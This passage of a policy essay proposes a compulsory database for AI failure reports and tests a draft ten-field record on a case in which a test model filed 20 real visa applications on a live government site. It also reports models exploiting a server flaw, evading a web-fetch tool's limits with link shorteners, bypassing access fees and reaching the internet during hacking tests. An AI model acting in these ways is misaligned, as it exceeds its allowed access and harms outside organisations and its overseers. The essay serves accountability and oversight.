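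Contracts would reach only the systems those customers buy, and a military buyer would keep many of the records secret. Nobody negotiates for the millions of people who use a chatbot at home, so making deposit compulsory for their cases would almost certainly require a law and an agency willing to fine companies that ignore it.

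## A draft deposit record, tested on one case

A law requiring deposit would also have to define what a company must hand over. The illustrative draft standard below combines lessons from the three science databases, and no organisation has adopted it. It has ten fields. A depositor that leaves any of them partly or wholly blank must choose a reason from a fixed list: "personal data", "weakness not yet fixed", "another party's request", "not retained", "not yet determined" or "not known to submitter".

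The test case is from 2026. During an evaluation, an Anthropic model was asked to fill in a practice copy of a visa application form, but it filed 20 applications on a live US government website. Anthropic reported the case itself and the government confirmed it, so the public information should be better than for most failures.

### Filling in the fields

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four categories of unintended action by Claude: submitting a sensitive form on a real website, using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, getting around a token or fee that restricted access to data, and using link-shortening services to evade the limits of its web-fetching tool. Anthropic left out the names of the organisations involved and some of the detail, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems and partly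 because the organisations asked it to.

Journalists supplied most of the specifics. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) gives the number and dates of the applications, which came from a State Department official. *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026), an article on a small news site, adds that the model was not a frontier model and may have closed the practice page itself. The table combines these two articles with Anthropic's overview and Hoefer's account. It lists a fact as missing if it appears in none of the four.

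| Field | Public information | Missing | Reason that might apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Event | The model submitted 20 incomplete non-immigrant visa applications through a public web form | Nothing essential | None needed |
| 2. Date and place | One application in May 2026 and 19 in August, on a State Department website | Exact days and times | No obvious reason |
| 3. System and version | A Claude model in testing, not a frontier model | Exact version, settings, server configuration | No obvious reason |
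| 4. Task | Complete a practice copy of the form | Wording of the instructions | No obvious reason |
| 5. Permissions | The model could reach the live internet | Whether Anthropic intended this, and what other tools the model had | No obvious reason |
| 6. Log | None | Prompts, actions, reasoning trace | "Personal data" or "another party's request", for parts of it |
| 7. Outcome | The department processed none of the applications and found no compromise of its systems | Nothing essential | None needed |
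| 8. Detection | Anthropic found the case in late September and told the department on 8 October | Exact day of discovery | No obvious reason |
| 9. Cause | The practice page failed to load, or the model closed it | Which of the two, and why the model went on to the real form | "Not yet determined" |
| 10. Runs | None | How many runs ended this way, out of how many, and the results of any reruns | No obvious reason |

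Two fields are complete, six are partial and two are blank. A reader can learn from the record what happened and that it did little harm. The record would be of little use to an engineer at another company who wants to know whether that company's agents might do the same.

Anthropic gives its reasons for withholding detail once, for all the cases together, so a reader can't tell which gaps they explain. They explain well enough why the agency isn't named, although a State Department official confirmed its involvement on the day the account came out. They don't obviously explain why the model version and number of runs are missing, since neither would expose a weakness in a government website. If Anthropic had to pick a reason for each field it left blank, it would probably have to fill in several of them.

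The cause field should allow more than one answer, because the kinds of cause that Ezell and colleagues distinguish can form a chain. A practice page that fails to load is an unavailable tool, which they class as part of the context. If the model closed the page, the chain may instead begin with a mistake by the model. In both cases, the agent also had more access than it needed for a practice form. Each cause in the chain should have its own evidence code.

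Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests of hacking skill. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the test environment to the open internet. A company filling in a single box for internet access might honestly have entered "no". Under permissions, the draft record therefore asks for the access the company intended, the access the system had, and what the model had been told about it.

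The last field should ask for the number of runs in which the reported failure could have happened, and the same four cases show why. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet during a hacking test. It found three cases, or one in 47,000. It later searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no further cases as serious as the four it knew by then, or one in 120 million. The second rate is about 2,500 times lower, although Claude had not become any safer.

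### From submission to a second version

Suppose Anthropic had deposited the visa case on 8 October, the day it told the State Department. The database would have issued an accession number at once, such as AF-000731, even if the record stayed closed, so that Anthropic, the department and any investigator could refer to the same case. Each run that ended in a real application would have had its own number under the case number. The public accounts don't show whether the 19 applications in August came from one run or from 19.

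Software would then compare the fields to check that the failure came before its discovery, that the counts (one application and 19) add up to 20, and that the stated version of the model existed in May. If Anthropic had entered "no internet access", the software would flag a conflict with an event on a live website. This kind of check is borrowed from the European sequence archive.

Anthropic would receive the validation report before the record became final, so the company could add the missing version number. Based on what is public, the report would list two complete fields out of ten, no log and no reruns. It would also state that Anthropic took at least four months to discover the May application, and then a week or two to tell the department about the whole set.

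Those dates also show a limit of any deposit rule, which can only cover failures that someone has noticed. Nobody appears to have noticed the first application until September, so no rule could have alerted Anthropic's engineers to it before August, when the model filed the other 19. Cross reports that the audit that found the applications began in July. If so, the company was already looking for unintended actions when the model filed most of the applications.

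A hold would cover individual fields instead of the whole record. A limit of 90 days from deposit seems reasonable, since many security researchers give software makers about that long to fix a flaw. The affected organisation could also ask for a hold. In October the White House task force demanded "immediate and full transparency" towards the public, according to Curi and colleagues, while the organisations involved were asking Anthropic not to name them. A rule written beforehand would at least settle who decides. Little in the visa case would need a hold, because the form was open to anyone.

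On release, the public would get the ten fields and a redacted log. A search for test agents that reached live government websites would bring up the visa case alongside similar ones from other companies. According to Cross, OpenAI disclosed in September that its agents had interacted with the sites of the Education Department, the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. One agent reportedly used login details it had found online to reach census data. At present, anyone looking for a common cause has to piece it together from company statements and news stories.

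Suppose an outside researcher reads the full log, finds that the model closed the practice page, and attaches a signed comment saying so. The database's staff could confirm the finding from the log, so they would correct the cause field and issue AF-000731.2, leaving Anthropic's original entry visible in the first version. They would not rule on why the model closed the page, and competing explanations would stay side by side.

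Company web pages offer nothing like this. Anthropic posted its October account at two addresses, and their timestamps show that one was last edited on 9 October and the other on 10 October. They don't show what changed, or whether any of the changes were substantive.

The record would need a third version after a fix. Cross reports that Anthropic has disabled live internet access for all agents in internal tests while it reviews its security. If Anthropic reran the task under those conditions, the model could not reach the State Department, so even a hundred clean runs would be no evidence that the model had changed. A better test would put a copy of the real site inside the closed network, make the practice page fail on purpose and count how often the model submits the form on the copy. The third version would record that count and list Anthropic's changes to the model separately from its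 changes to the model's surroundings.

### Records that could help attackers

The visa log is probably harmless, but a log of Claude using a software flaw to run commands on a server could teach somebody else to do it. Biologists faced a similar risk in 2013, when scientists in California found what they believed was a new type of botulinum toxin. They published their findings but kept the gene sequence out of GenBank, because no antitoxin was known to work against the toxin. The sequence later became public, and tests showed that an existing antitoxin neutralised the toxin.

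A temporary gap of this kind would be enough for a flaw in one website, which its owner can repair. It suits attacks on the models themselves less well. The same trick may work on several companies' models, so a repair by one company leaves the others exposed. And if a company has released a model's weights, it can't repair the copies people have already downloaded, so a gap that lasted until the weakness was fixed might never end.

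Other developers need the warning, so the database could let them see such a record during the hold. But each additional reader makes a leak more likely, and some readers would be the depositor's competitors. A fixed end date that the company must justify extending is probably the best available compromise, but some records would come out too early.

Some content should never enter the public record. If a model has written workable instructions for a weapon, other researchers need to know what kind of request produced them and how complete they were, but not the instructions themselves. The database could store a description and a digital fingerprint of the text, while a government laboratory kept the original. An investigator could use the fingerprint to confirm that nobody had altered the original.

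### Private data in logs

For private data, the nearest model is dbGaP, an NIH archive that links people's genes to their health. Anyone can read a description of each study. Data on individual participants is under controlled access, which means a researcher has to apply with a specific purpose and the backing of an institution, and an NIH committee decides. Approved users promise not to try to identify anybody.

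It can be hard to tell what is safe to leave open. In 2008 geneticists showed that summary statistics about a group could reveal whether a particular person had been in it to anyone who already had that person's DNA. NIH then moved many of those statistics behind the same barrier. The people running an AI database should expect similar surprises, for example from details that look harmless in one record but identify somebody when combined with another record.

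Controlled access suits test logs well because a test often has no real user. In the visa case, the main check would be whether the model had typed a real person's details into the forms. Agents that use the internet can also pick up other people's data, and one of Anthropic's four categories consists of cases in which Claude reached restricted data.

Ordinary conversations are much harder. People in genetic studies usually sign a consent form, but chatbot users haven't agreed to become research subjects, and neither have the relatives and colleagues they write about. Deleting names doesn't help much when a message mentions someone's job, town and illness. A committee that reviewed every application carefully would also be slow, and a warning about a current model loses much of its value after six months.

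England's OpenSAFELY system is a stricter alternative, used for medical records. Researchers write their analysis code using dummy data, then send it to run on the real records and get back only checked results. This would work for counting how often a certain failure occurs, but not for finding out why a model obeyed a hidden instruction, because someone has to read that exchange closely. For many conversations, then, the company would keep the log, and the database would hold only a description and the reason the log is missing.

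### Evidence that the developer controls

An FDA inspector can visit a hospital and compare a drug company's trial data with patient records that the company did not write. Most AI failures leave no such independent record. The visa case is an exception, since the State Department received the applications and could count them. If the model had submitted 20 forms to a practice site and one had contained something alarming, only Anthropic would have known.

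Even a company that wants to find its failures may miss some. Anthropic published three hacking cases on 30 July after scanning 141,000 transcripts. The scan relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and it missed a set that also involved internet access. Anthropic found these in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR, and one contained a fourth case, from January. Anthropic then ran the wider search. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of the 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those.

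The episode is a good argument for outside access, because the missing transcripts came to light when Anthropic had to prepare evidence for somebody else. It also shows how much outsiders depend on Anthropic. METR could not have known that the set was incomplete, and the reviewer in the wider search was a model from the same family as the models being investigated.

The company also decides which cases are serious enough to mention. In September Anthropic reported that the wider search had found nothing else of similar or worse severity. A month later it disclosed the visa forms and the other unintended actions, which it considers much less severe. The two statements are compatible, but outsiders had no way to apply a different threshold. A deposit rule should instead define which cases a company must deposit.

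Tampering is easier to deal with than omission. Hoefer notes that the federal practices of October 2026 call for tamper-resistant logs. Each company could strengthen them by sending the database a daily fingerprint of all its test logs, without the logs themselves. If the company later altered or deleted a log, the remaining files would no longer match the fingerprint. As in trial registration, the company would commit itself before anyone knows which logs will matter.

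Fingerprints can't show that the company logged everything, and they can't make it deposit a failure it has found. That would take an authority with the power to inspect, as the FDA has.

### No agreed measure of quality

A validation report can score how complete a record is, but not whether its explanation is right. Withholding some of the logs to test the explanation, as crystallographers withhold some of their data to calculate R-free, works only for failures that happen many times.

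An experiment can sometimes test a cause more directly. Anthropic could use the closed copy of the visa site and make the practice page fail in a random half of the runs. If the model went on to the real form in 40 of 100 runs when the page failed and in none of 100 when it loaded, the failed page would clearly be part of the cause, but not the whole cause, since the model carried on as instructed in the other 60. Such tests require the original model and a model failure that happens fairly often, and many cases will have neither.

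Severity is even harder, because it depends partly on values. The task force called the activity Anthropic had disclosed "unauthorized and fraudulent", while Anthropic described the real-world impact as minimal. More data would not settle the disagreement, since neither side disputes how many forms the model submitted or what happened to them.

Large drug trials partly solve this problem by having a committee of doctors who don't know which treatment each patient received decide whether a death or illness counts towards the result. A panel could grade AI failures in the same way, from records without the company's name, and the database could publish how often the panel's members agreed. The details would sometimes reveal the company. The rate of agreement would still be useful, particularly if it was low, because researchers would then know not to base statistics on the grades.

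### Which lessons carry over

The table sets the main practices of the three databases against these difficulties.

| Practice in biology or medicine | Verdict for AI failures | What would have to change, or why it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent identifier with numbered versions | Carries over | Add a separate version number for the AI system |
| Required fields with a list of reasons for gaps | Carries over | Audit the reasons, because companies gain more from hiding facts than biologists do |
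| Software that writes the metadata during the work | Carries over | Developers would have to build it into their logging |
| Automatic comparison of fields | Carries over | It catches contradictions but not a consistent lie |
| Hold period | Carries over with changes | Hold single fields, set an end date, and consider warning other developers first |
| Controlled access | Carries over with changes | Suitable for tests, but many users' conversations would stay with the company |
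| Registration before the result | Carries over with changes | Possible for planned tests, while ordinary use needs a count of uses |
| Validation report | Carries over with changes | Score the record, not the company or the seriousness of the failure |
| Comments and corrections by outsiders | Carries over with changes | Staff overrule the company only on facts they can check |
| Reanalysis of deposited evidence | Carries over with changes | Outsiders can reread a log, but only the company can rerun a closed model |
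| Expert checking of every record | Carries over with changes | Affordable for thousands of cases, but not for hundreds of thousands |
| Journals as gatekeepers | Fails for companies | It works for academics, but a company can keep its customers without publishing |
| Reliance on the depositor's wish for credit | Fails | A failure brings its owner embarrassment and perhaps a lawsuit |
| One quality scale for the whole archive | Fails for now | Nobody has an agreed test of whether an explanation is right |
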